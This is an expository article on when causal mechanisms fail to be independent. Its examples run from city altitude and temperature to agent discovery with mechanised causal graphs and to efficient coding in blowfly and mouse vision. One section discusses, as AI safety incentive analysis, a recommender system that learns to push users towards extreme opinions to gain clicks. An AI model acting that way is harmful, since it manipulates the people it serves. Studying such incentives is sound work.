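# When causal mechanisms are not independent of their inputs: tuning, selection, feedback and adaptive agents

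## What it means for causal mechanisms to be independent

A causal model describes a system by its mechanisms. A mechanism is the process that produces one variable from its direct causes, such as the physics that makes high places cold or the rule a bank uses to decide on loan applications. Most methods that use causal models, in both economics and machine learning, assume that a system's mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the atmosphere cools a mountain village in the same way however many mountain villages a country has. Where the assumption holds, a mechanism learned in one place can be used in another, and changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. It does not always hold, because evolution, engineering and learning fit mechanisms to the inputs those mechanisms usually receive, and people change their behaviour in response to the rules used to judge them.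 Explaining what goes wrong in these cases requires separating two requirements that the assumption combines and that are easily confused.

### Causes, effects and interventions

Let X be a cause and Y its effect, both of them random variables, that is, quantities that take different values with certain probabilities. A structural causal model writes each variable as an assignment, which computes it from its direct causes and from a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, a textbook, use an example that in this notation reads

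X := N_X
Y := 4X + N_Y

where the two noise terms are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := marks a direction. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse, which a causal graph shows as an arrow, X → Y.

An intervention replaces one of these assignments and keeps the others. Setting X to 2, written do(X := 2), gives Y a mean of 8 and a variance of 1. Setting Y to 2 does not affect X, which keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. Observing that Y equals 2, by contrast, gives evidence about X, which has a mean of 8/17 (about 0.47) and a variance of 1/17 among such cases. Peters and colleagues compare this with whitening a person's teeth, which has no effect on whether the person smokes, although the colour of the teeth is a clue to it. An intervention can also be less drastic than fixing a value and change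 only the noise or only the formula.

### Two ways to factorise the same data

The standard example in this literature, also from Peters and colleagues, concerns the altitude A and the average annual temperature T of the cities in a country. The joint distribution P(A,T) records how often each combination of the two occurs, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

P(A,T) = P(A) · P(T|A)
P(A,T) = P(T) · P(A|T)

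Both equations hold for any data, so we cannot tell from the arithmetic which one follows the causal order, but we can tell from a thought experiment. Raising the ground under a city would make the city colder, while heating the city would not change its altitude. Altitude therefore causes temperature, and only the first equation is a product of mechanisms. In *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) call this the causal or disentangled factorisation. With more variables, it is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. They call every other way of splitting the joint distribution entangled.

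The difference shows when we add a second country. Austrians and Swiss may have founded their cities at different altitudes, so that P(A) differs between the countries, while the same physics produces temperature from altitude in both. As a made-up example, suppose that cities are either high or low and either cold or mild, and that a fifth of Austrian cities and half of Swiss ones are high.

| | Austria | Switzerland |
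|---|---|---|
| Share of cities that are high | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Share of high cities that are cold | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of low cities that are cold | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of all cities that are cold | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Share of cold cities that are high | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Share of mild cities that are high | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The first three rows are the causal factorisation, and the last three follow from them. In Austria, for example, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 of all cities are cold, and 0.18 of all cities are both cold and high. Someone who learned in Austria to predict temperature from altitude can do the same in Switzerland without any correction, but someone who learned there to guess altitude from temperature would give a cold Swiss city a 53 per cent chance of being high, when the correct figure is 82 per cent. The physics is the same in both countries, but by Bayes' rule P(A|T)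 equals P(T|A)·P(A)/P(T), so it also depends on the pattern of settlement and changes when that pattern does.

Real climates are more complicated, since two towns at the same altitude can differ in latitude or exposure to wind. Peters and colleagues call the setting idealised and do not doubt that counterexamples exist.

### The principle and its two senses

Peters and colleagues draw their principle of independent mechanisms from such cases. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". When the only variables are a cause X and its effect Y, this means that the mechanism P(Y|X) is independent of the input distribution P(X), which gives how often the mechanism receives each value of X.

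There is dependence by "influence" when changing one mechanism or input distribution causes another mechanism to change. The rate at which air cools with height does not depend in this way on where people live, because it would stay the same if a government moved half of Austria's population uphill.

"Information" concerns what one could work out. A complete list of the altitudes of Austrian cities gives no clue to how fast air cools with height. There is dependence by information when knowing one mechanism or input distribution does tell something about another, whether or not either still influences the other. (The formal version measures this by description length: two mechanisms are independent if knowing one does not allow a shorter description of the other.)

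In both senses, the principle is about how the mechanism connecting altitude to temperature relates to the process that placed the cities, not whether the variables are correlated. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated because that mechanism connects them.

The information sense applies even to a single data set in which nothing has changed. Suppose all of a country's cities lie near 200, 800 or 1,500 metres. Their temperatures will then cluster around three values, and for temperatures in each cluster, P(A|T) will be concentrated near one of the three altitudes. P(T) and P(A|T) therefore both reflect where people settled, and anyone who knows P(T) can guess part of the shape of P(A|T). P(A) and P(T|A) have no such feature in common. Peters and colleagues set a version of this as an exercise, in which noise blurs sharp peaks.

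Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that the two senses are separate principles because they fail under different conditions. Independence of influence fails when no physically possible action can change one mechanism alone. Independence of information fails when knowing one mechanism tells us about another. Their example is a person who enters a dim, unfamiliar room, finds a push button where a toggle switch would usually be, and guesses at once that it works the lights. Buttons and toggle switches do not act on one another, but knowing what one does tells us a good deal about the other because people build similar objects for similar purposes. Pressing the button and checking the toggle switch for changes would not reveal this dependence.

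*Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for causal inference, derives the principle from two assumptions that users of structural causal models commonly make anyway, that the noise terms are independent and that each assignment is autonomous. Interventions also rely on the principle. To compute the effect of do(X := 2), one replaces the assignment for X and assumes that the others do not change.

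### Why independence promises robust prediction

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Covariate shift is the special case in which P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Moving from Austrian to Swiss cities is a covariate shift for a model that predicts temperature from altitude, but not for one that predicts altitude from temperature.

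Peters and colleagues give a reason to keep using P(Y|X) when the inputs change. If X causes Y and the principle holds, finding that the new inputs differ from the old ones provides no information about whether the mechanism has changed too. It may have, so the argument doesn't guarantee that P(Y|X) stays the same, but without a better candidate, the old mechanism remains the sensible one to use.

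The argument also works only from cause to effect. In recognising handwritten digits, for example, the label causes the measurement, because the writer's intention causes the image. Suppose a label Y is either 0 or 1, and a measurement X equals the label plus some noise, so that the measurements form two humps, one around 0 and one around 1. If the humps are equally large, the two labels are equally likely at a measurement of exactly 0.5. Now suppose the hump around 1 grows to hold 80 per cent of the cases. The natural explanation is that label 1 has become more common and the noise has stayed the same. In that case, the probability of label 1 at a measurement of 0.5 is 0.8, so a model that kept its old P(Y|X) would be wrong, and the change in the inputs was evidence of that.

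Semi-supervised learning offers some empirical support for the information sense. The model receives extra inputs without their outcomes, which can inform it only about P(X). These inputs should be of little use if X causes Y, but may help if Y causes X. Peters and colleagues report a meta-study of published results in which every data set that benefited involved predicting a cause from its effect, had a hidden common cause, or had an unclear causal structure. The unclear cases weaken this evidence. They also construct an exception in which P(X) helps even though X is the cause. The learner cannot avoid making a mistake somewhere, and knowing P(X) lets it make the mistake where there are few cases.

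For systems with many variables, *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. In an entangled factorisation, the same change tends to affect many or all of the factors. In the table above, only P(A) changes between Austria and Switzerland in the causal factorisation, while both P(T) and P(A|T) change in the other. After a shift, a causal model therefore needs updating only in the factors that changed, whereas a non-causal model needs refitting as a whole, as *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) notes. To find the causal direction, *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) scores each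 candidate graph by how many of its conditional distributions change between environments and prefers the lowest score. In the table, the causal graph scores one and the other graph scores two.

Independence alone does not make changes sparse. It rules out coordinated changes, but unrelated changes could still happen at the same time, so the hypothesis also needs the premise that changes are uncommon. If each of ten mechanisms changed with probability 0.1, independently of the rest, one would change on average, and all ten would change together once in ten billion cases. Researchers still assume this premise rather than derive it. For example, *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that shifts in different variables are independent and that the probability of any one mechanism differing between two settings is below one half.

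### Autonomy in early econometrics

Economists had the idea long before machine learning researchers did. In the 1930s and 1940s, Ragnar Frisch and his student Trygve Haavelmo asked which equations about an economy would still hold if the rest of it changed, and called such relations autonomous. Hoover (2012), in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, notes that many regard Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) as the foundation document of modern econometrics. Schölkopf and colleagues credit Haavelmo with the assumption that changing one structural assignment leaves the others unchanged. Haavelmo was careful about what carries over from the past to a new economic regime. A discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* suggests that it may be the value of a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given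 x.

In 1962, as Peters and colleagues recount, Leonid Hurwicz added the qualification that an equation is structural relative to a domain of modifications, the set of changes under which it stays the same. On this view, it makes little sense to call a mechanism invariant without saying which changes it is invariant to.

### Mechanisms tuned to each other

Some changes lie outside any such domain because somebody has coordinated them. With the numbers above, a planner could raise the share of cold cities in Austria from 0.34 to 0.55 and keep P(A|T) exactly as it was. This would require raising the share of high cities from 0.20 to about 0.30 and also altering the climate so that 96 per cent of high cities and 37 per cent of low ones were cold. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes actions of this kind as contrived. Peters and colleagues would count them as a violation of the principle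 at the level of interventions.

Nobody will deliberately coordinate cities with weather, but in other systems the coordination comes about by itself. For that reason, Peters and colleagues caution that their principle may fail where design or evolution has tuned a system's mechanisms to each other. Beretta (2026) gives two medical cases in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*. An immune system changes its response to a virus with past exposure, so the mechanism depends on the inputs it has received. A virus may also adapt to a vaccine, so that a mechanism no doctor set out to alter changes after the intervention.

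Independence can fail in several ways. Evolution and engineering shape a mechanism around its usual inputs, so its form carries information about them. Learning does this to a model within a single training run. Selecting cases for the data according to their outcomes can make mechanisms look connected or changed when they are neither. In a system with feedback, outputs become part of later inputs. People who know how a lender or a school will judge them change the features used to judge them. A prediction can change the outcome it was about if people act on it, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to avoid a road. When several learners share an environment, each is part of what the others are learning about, so the rules each one faces change as the others improve.

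## How one mechanism can depend on another, and what this says about agents

In an ordinary causal graph, the nodes are variables such as altitude and temperature. A mechanism appears only as the arrows into a variable, so the graph cannot show that one mechanism depends on another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Discovering Agents* by giving each mechanism its own node. They wanted to find out by experiment which parts of a system are agents, such as people or firms. They also conclude that the independence principle fails for agents and for whatever agents adapt to.

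### Mechanisms as nodes

In a mechanised causal model, the ordinary variables are called object-level variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that produces it. For example, the value of temperature's mechanism variable is the whole relationship P(T|A) between altitude and temperature, not any one temperature. An arrow runs from every mechanism variable to its object-level variable. Arrows called mechanism edges may also run from one mechanism variable to another. They represent dependence by influence and point to the rule that responds.

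Mechanism edges can arise from ordinary cause and effect. Kenton and colleagues show this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward in one round influences how the program picks in the next. If we leave the separate rounds out of the graph, this influence appears as an edge from the rule that produces rewards to the rule that produces choices.

An object-level intervention changes a value after all the rules have settled, while a mechanism intervention changes a rule in time for other rules to respond. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) links this distinction to whether an intervention comes before or after agents choose their policies, which are the sets of decision rules they follow. For example, firms can take a sales tax into account if the government announces it before they set their prices, but not if it taxes sales they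 have already agreed. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea to agents who each know about some of the interventions but not others.

### The mouse and the cheese

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It decides to go left or right (D), ends up on one of the outer squares (X), and either finds cheese there or does not (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore succeeds if the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

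0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds in the other 30 per cent of cases. The table shows what happens when the ice or the usual place of the cheese changes.

| Chance of ending up where intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

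Suppose the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1. If the mouse's decision rule is already fixed, the mouse keeps heading right and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the mouse can first learn about the change over many trials, it switches to heading left and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The ice and the cheese are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the decision rule could change.

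Write M_D for the mouse's decision rule, M_X for the rule by which the ice turns intentions into positions, and M_U for the rule that places the cheese. The graph is then

D → X → U
M_X → M_D ← M_U

together with an arrow from each mechanism variable to its own object-level variable. An experimenter can find the mechanism edges by holding everything else fixed and varying one rule at a time. Moving from the first row of the table to the second changes only the cheese, and the best decision changes with it. Moving from the first row to the third changes only the ice, with the same result.

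The two edges differ because the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake but cares about its position only as a way to get cheese. Suppose an experimenter starts handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse learns this. It then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its response to M_X disappears. Its response to M_U does not depend on any later effect, because nothing in the graph comes after the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an edge like the one from M_U to M_D terminal.

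Formally, a terminal edge must pass two tests. The response must continue when experimenters cut off the effects of the variable whose rule they are changing. It must also stop when they cut off the effects of the variable that responds. For example, if the mouse's choice made no difference to where it ended up, the mouse would have no reason to track the cheese. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism. It is a utility, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake, if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. This procedure labels D a decision and U a utility without assuming beforehand that the mouse is an agent.

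### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton and colleagues use this to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on what it would do under other conditions, not on how well its present behaviour serves some purpose.

A rock can happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It then stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Definitions based only on actual behaviour have difficulty excluding the rock, because its size is optimal for reducing the flow.

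Thermostats are harder to classify. If somebody replaces a heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the device on when the room is cold, and so make the room colder. By itself, then, the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooling device, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does meet the definition. By the same reasoning, so would the rock together with a plumber who had picked it for that pipe. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires agents to adapt when the link between actions and outcomes changes. It treats the thermostat as a reactive policy, which maps the current temperature to an action without using memory.

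The same split appears in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A policy that engineers have trained and then frozen will generally keep its rule when its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy. A policy with a memory can be an exception, because it may detect during use that its actions have new effects and change what it does, even though its parameters stay the same.

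Whether something is an agent therefore depends on where we draw its boundary. Kenton and colleagues accept this and consider it an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

In a follow-up, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that somebody must label each variable as a mechanism or an object-level variable before the test of adaptation can be applied, and that the test can only give a yes-or-no answer. They propose a graded measure: how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse can see which side the cheese is on. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a choice between two options. One that does so 80 per cent of the time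 scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. The measure does not replace the test of adaptation, however, because a mouse following a frozen rule and a learning mouse get the same score if they behave alike in the present environment.

### Where the independence principle fails

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a mechanism violates the independence principle if it is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one, meaning that the best decision rule depends on it. In the example, all three mechanisms violate the principle: the mouse's decision rule, the ice and the placing of the cheese.

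The mouse example violates the principle in both senses. Moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, which is dependence by influence. Someone who knows that the mouse rarely slips, and sees it always heading right, can work out that the cheese is usually on the right, which is dependence by information. The influence runs only one way, since retraining the mouse would not move the cheese. But the information runs both ways, so even a mechanism that nothing acts on can fail to be independent in the informational sense. Kenton and colleagues expect such violations in sociological data and in data that reinforcement learning agents produce during training. When several agents learn together, each one's rule can be strategically relevant to the others.

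The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that agents always play a best response, meaning that after any change to a mechanism they choose the decision rule with the highest expected utility. Real mice may learn slowly or not notice the change, so an experiment could miss the edge. Even a perfect learner may not respond to a moderate change. If the chance of cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.6, success going right drops from 70 to 55 per cent, but right is still the better choice, so the rule stays the same. The method therefore also assumes that experimenters can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.

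Kenton and colleagues also assume (Assumption 4) that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges, which they describe as a weak form of the independence principle. This means that only a decision's rule is adjusted for the sake of its consequences, so their proof cannot show that agents are the only source of violations. Their method also makes mistakes when agents share a goal. When applied to a person and a robot that assists them, it attributes all the decisions to one agent.

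### A hidden edge in a recommender system

Leaving out a mechanism edge can reverse a conclusion about safety. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal graphs to work out what an AI system would gain from influencing. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and receives a reward for clicks. People with extreme opinions may click more predictably, so the system could benefit from making users' opinions more extreme. They propose instead rewarding the system for predicted clicks, computed from a model of the user's original opinion. The posts can still change the user's opinion, but no arrow leads from the changed opinion to the reward, so they concluded that the system would have no incentive to control the user's opinion.

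Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers would commonly fit the click model to data about past users. Suppose angry posts made those users angrier, and they then clicked more. The model would predict many clicks for angry posts, and a system rewarded for predicted clicks would learn to recommend them, even though the present user's later opinion never enters the reward. If past users had reacted differently, the click model would differ, and so would the policy trained on it. In a mechanised graph, this dependence is a path from the rule by which opinions change, through the rule that computes the reward, to the system's decision rule. By the test of adaptation, the system does influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

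The original graph fits either reading because it contains no mechanism variables. Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different procedure for predicting clicks, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes in more detail. That paper also simulates recommender systems whose users become more active when they get good recommendations. Removing the incentive to control users slowed the drift in their preferences but, as the paper notes, was not enough to ensure safety. Preferences drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happens with any accurate recommender, whatever its incentives.

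Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust incentives read off an ordinary graph only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming edge.

### Does every violation come from a missing variable?

One could object that none of these cases really violates the independence principle and that the graph is just too small. For the mouse, we could add a variable for the season, which determines where the cheese usually is, and describe the mouse by the rule "go where the cheese has usually been". The season then influences both the cheese and the mouse's direction, but the mouse's rule is the same all year. We could also add the thermostat's designer, the evolutionary history of an immune system, or the deployed model that people are responding to. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, arguing that a mechanism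 that appears to drift is often a fixed one that we observe only in part. For example, pushing a door opens it on some days and not on others only because somebody sometimes locks it.

Mechanism edges can summarise ordinary causes that the graph leaves out, as in the example of the program that picks options. *Phenomenological Causality* also shows that if outside variables control the actions performed on a system, we can add those variables to its graph as ordinary causes. The paper then proves that if no omitted variable is a common cause of two that remain, a change to one mechanism in the larger graph changes at most one mechanism in the smaller graph. The season fails this condition because it influences both the mouse and the cheese. If the graph omits it, a change of season appears as two changes, one in how often the mouse heads right and one in how often the cheese is there.

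In some cases there is no variable to add. *Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on its previous level and on outside pressures. With no outside pressure, a stress level of 0.4 falls to about 0.14 in one step, while a level of 0.6 rises to about 0.74. Someone who had studied only calm people would conclude that stress fades by itself and would be wrong about stressed people, even though the same equations apply to both.

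The main reply to the objection is that people use these models to make robustness claims, which say that a system will keep performing under a stated range of changes. Such a claim is about the model somebody actually uses, which is usually the smaller one. If a model has learned from summer data that the mouse goes right, its winter predictions will be wrong, even if a larger model that included the season would have got them right. Similarly, the thermostat's designers would have built something else if they had known about the new cooling device, but that does not help the device's owner.

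The larger model helps only if we know the rules it adds. For the mouse, we would need to know how fast it learns. If it takes 20 trials to switch sides after the cheese moves, it will succeed in about 62 of the first 100 trials. If it never switches, it will succeed in about 30. Such rules are hard to recover from data. Willig and colleagues tested an algorithm that estimates how many different linear mechanisms connect two variables. It gave the right number in 81 of 100 data sets with one mechanism, 54 with two, 22 with three and 7 with four. In most of the failures with several mechanisms, it gave no answer.

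An agent that can experiment may do better. Zhao and colleagues represent the world as a meta-causal graph, a set of causal graphs with a rule for which one applies in the current state. Their agent learns this meta-causal graph by intervening where it is most uncertain about what causes what. In a simulated chemistry task with unfamiliar, partly corrupted states, the learned model predicted what would happen next with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 per cent for the best earlier method and 31 per cent for a plain neural network. The lead over the earlier method is small, since the two methods' results varied by about 14 and 10 points over eight runs. Performance fell markedly when the model allowed for fewer graphs than the environment contained. Zhao and colleagues also note that some states are unreachable by any sequence of interventions, so an agent may have no way to test which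 causal relationships hold there.

The added rules must also be stable. Zhao and colleagues assume that the meta-causal graph as a whole never changes, which is reasonable for a door and its lock. It is less reasonable when the missing variable is a designer, because designers are agents too. How they design thermostats depends on what heaters do, what customers want and what the law allows, so Kenton and colleagues' argument implies that the designers' decision rule is not independent of those mechanisms either. We could add a further rule for how designers respond to those mechanisms, but it would have to be known and stable too.

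It may not even be clear which larger graph is right. *Phenomenological Causality* proposes starting from a set of elementary actions and defining causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. The graph then depends on what people can do. In one example, the two variables are the amount of food each rabbit in a hutch eats and the total they all eat. When there is plenty of food, adding a rabbit raises the total but not the amount per rabbit, so the amount per rabbit counts as the cause and the total as the effect. When food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit and leaves the total unchanged, so the direction reverses.

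Cohen (2022) makes a similar point in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* about a robot that sets up dominoes. Pushing a different domino can reverse many of the causal arrows, so no single graph describes even this simple setting well.

On this approach, the mouse's graph D → X → U is valid for an experimenter who can move the cheese in a single trial, because that changes only one mechanism, but not for someone who can only change the season, because that also alters the mouse's behaviour. *Phenomenological Causality* leaves open why some actions should count as more elementary than others.

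## Mechanisms tuned to their inputs by evolution and engineering

A tuned mechanism is one whose form some process has fitted to the inputs it usually receives. An engineer designs a bridge for the traffic it will carry, and natural selection shapes an eye for the scenes an animal lives among. A mouse that is still learning keeps adjusting its rule to where the cheese is, but the bridge does not change when the traffic does, and the eye may not change when the scenes do. The mechanism's form carries information about its usual inputs even if they no longer influence it.

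### A code built for one set of probabilities

Suppose a device sends messages made up of four symbols, A, B, C and D, as strings of bits. An engineer who knows that the symbols occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 can save space by giving common symbols short strings: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The average length is then

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per symbol.

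A code that ignored the probabilities would use 2 bits for every symbol. Now suppose the probabilities are reversed, so that D is the commonest symbol and A and B are the rarest. The same code now averages

1/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 2.625 bits per symbol,

which is worse than the untuned code. If the messages alternate between the two sets of probabilities, the tuned code is the better choice only if the original set applies more than about 71 per cent of the time.

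The encoder still turns A into 0 and D into 111, so P(Y|X) is the same and only P(X) has changed, which makes this a covariate shift. Anyone who had learned to predict the encoder's output from its input would still be right every time, but the encoder now does the job it was built for less well. Anyone who claims that a tuned mechanism is robust therefore has to say whether they mean that it will stay the same or that it will keep performing well.

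The code also preserves a record of the old messages. A string of length L is ideal for a symbol with probability 2^(−L), so someone who found the device could infer the old probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 from the lengths 1, 2, 3 and 3. Those probabilities no longer hold and today's messages do not affect the code, so this is dependence by information without dependence by influence. The inference is only approximate, since the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have led to the same lengths. It also requires knowing that somebody chose the code to be short.

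### Contrast in the blowfly's eye

Neuroscientists have long suspected that evolution tuned the senses in a similar way. Among the hypotheses in Barlow (1961), the one that received the most space was that sensory relays recode the messages they receive, because these are highly redundant. This became known as the efficient coding hypothesis. In its classic form, it holds that neurons transmit as much information about the environment as their limited range of responses allows. The information that a response Y carries about a stimulus X is

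I(X,Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the responses, a measure of how varied they are, and H(Y|X) is the part of this variety that is only noise. Without noise, the second term does not vary with the code, and a neuron with a fixed set of responses transmits most when it uses all of them equally often.

In 1981, Simon Laughlin tested this on the blowfly's large monopolar cells, visual neurons that respond to contrast. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and, separately, how strongly the cells responded to sudden changes in contrast. The response curve closely resembled the cumulative distribution of natural contrasts, which gives the share of observed contrasts at or below each value. Park and Pillow (2026), in *Bayesian efficient coding*, note that many people regard this as the first experimental confirmation of Barlow's theory.

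To see why this shape uses all responses equally, suppose a cell has only four response levels and contrasts range from −1 to 1. A quarter of natural contrasts lie below −0.2, a quarter between −0.2 and 0, a quarter between 0 and 0.2, and a quarter above 0.2. A curve that follows the cumulative distribution moves up one level at −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so each level occurs 25 per cent of the time and each response carries 2 bits. If the cell instead divided the range into four equal widths, it would change level at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If only 5 per cent of contrasts lay below −0.5 and another 5 per cent above 0.5, the levels would occur 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time, and a response would carry about 1.47 bits on average.

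The same holds for a continuous response. If F is the cumulative distribution of the input X, the responses F(X) are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 30 per cent below 0.3, 60 per cent below 0.6, and so on.

Laughlin could thus predict the shape of a mechanism from its inputs alone. Under the independence principle this should be impossible, because contrast causes the cell's response, and one should learn nothing about the mechanism from data about the cause.

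However, this resemblance could arise without tuning, because many neurons have S-shaped response curves and the cumulative distribution of any bell-shaped quantity is also S-shaped. Stronger evidence comes from cases where the mechanism differs when the inputs differ.

### What the tuning is for

Park and Pillow reexamined Laughlin's data to see whether some other goal explained the curve better than maximising information. They supposed that the rest of the brain uses the response to estimate the contrast, and that the penalty for an error is its size raised to the power p. An error four times as large is penalised sixteen times as much when p = 2, but only twice as much when p = 1/2. As p approaches zero, the size of the error stops mattering and the goal becomes maximising information.

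Of the exponents tested, which ran from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5, p = 1/2 fit best, though a value between 0 and 0.5 might fit better. On ten points read off Laughlin's graph, its root-mean-square error was 0.015, compared with 0.051 for the information-maximising curve. The two curves look alike, but the measured curve implies that the cell uses its middle responses more often than its extreme ones, whereas a cell that maximised information would use all of them equally.

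A short calculation shows how the goal shapes the curve. Suppose the cell has many response levels, f(x) is the density of contrast x in nature, and w(x) is the width of the range of contrasts that share one level. The average cost is then proportional to the integral of f(x) · w(x)^p. The integral of 1/w(x) is the number of levels, which is fixed. The cost is lowest when

1/w(x) is proportional to f(x)^(1/(1+p)).

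The left-hand side is the number of levels per unit of contrast, which is the steepness of the response curve. Suppose one contrast is eight times as common as another. The curve should be eight times as steep at the more common contrast if the cell maximises information, four times if p = 1/2, and twice if p = 2. When large errors matter more, the cell uses more of its levels for rare, extreme contrasts, so each of those levels occurs less often.

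The reanalysis therefore proposes a different goal for the tuning, but the curve is still tuned to its inputs, because the distribution of contrasts determines the curve under either goal. The choice of goal does affect the distribution inferred from the curve. If the curve is four times as steep at one contrast as at another, the first contrast is four times as common if the goal is to maximise information, and eight times as common under the goal proposed by the reanalysis.

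The evidence for the exponent is weaker. Park and Pillow caution that the result depends on the scale used to measure contrast, and that different combinations of goals and constraints can lead to the same curve. When they applied the method to a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, the best exponent was 5.75 under one assumption about the distribution of motion and 8.5 under another. They do not treat either number as an estimate of what that neuron optimises.

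Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023) offer one possible reason for p = 1/2 in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*. They imagined a fly that repeatedly chooses between two flowers or fruits, where higher contrast means more food. The fly loses little food by confusing two nearly equal flowers and a lot by confusing very different ones. The response curve that gets it the most food is the one for p = 1/2, and this curve matched Laughlin's measurements without any fitted parameters. Park and Pillow used the same measurements, so the match offers an explanation for p = 1/2 but not further evidence for it. Schaffner and colleagues call the match anecdotal, because nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness.

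Experiments with 25 and 61 people tested the idea more directly. Participants judged which of two striped patterns was closer to diagonal. One version paid a fixed amount for every correct answer, while the other paid more the closer the chosen pattern was to diagonal. Both versions used the same distribution of patterns, in which nearly horizontal and vertical ones were the most common. With fixed payments, accuracy stayed about the same during training. When the payment depended on the pattern, accuracy improved more for the rare diagonal patterns than for the common ones, as the theory predicted.

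In this experiment, the mechanism changed but P(X) did not. A tuned mechanism depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as how common each input is, so someone inferring P(X) from the mechanism can confuse the two.

### Whitening in the retina

The blowfly's response curve concerns one quantity at a time. Whole images have a further source of redundancy because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so cells that each signalled the brightness of one point would mostly repeat each other. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argue that the retina removes as much of this redundancy as it can, a process known as whitening.

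For example, two neighbouring points can be described by the brightness they share and the difference between them. The points are usually similar, so the shared part might have a variance of 4 and the difference a variance of 1/4, with no correlation between the two. A whitening filter multiplies the shared part by 1/2 and the difference by 2. Both then have a variance of 1, so they take up equal amounts of the cells' range.

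Noise limits how much whitening is useful. If light is scarce and noise adds a variance of 1 to each part before the filter, doubling the difference produces a signal with a variance of 1 and noise with a variance of 4. Atick and Redlich therefore expect less whitening in dim light, and their theory predicts how the retina's filters should vary with the average light level. The best amount of whitening also depends on the goal. Park and Pillow show that when large errors are costly, the best filters whiten less, even with little noise. In some cases they leave the correlations in the image unchanged or strengthen them.

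A mouse's view changes from dim ground to bright sky, which makes it a good test of whether the retina is tuned to its input. Many retinal cells respond to light in a small central area and subtract a signal from the area around it. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* (Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues, 2023) used a model of efficient coding to predict how these areas should vary across the retina. The model predicted that cells receiving light from higher in the view would have smaller centres and stronger surrounds, and that at the horizon the upper half of the surround would be much stronger than the lower half. Gupta and colleagues then measured 31,135 cells in 11 retinas and found all three patterns.

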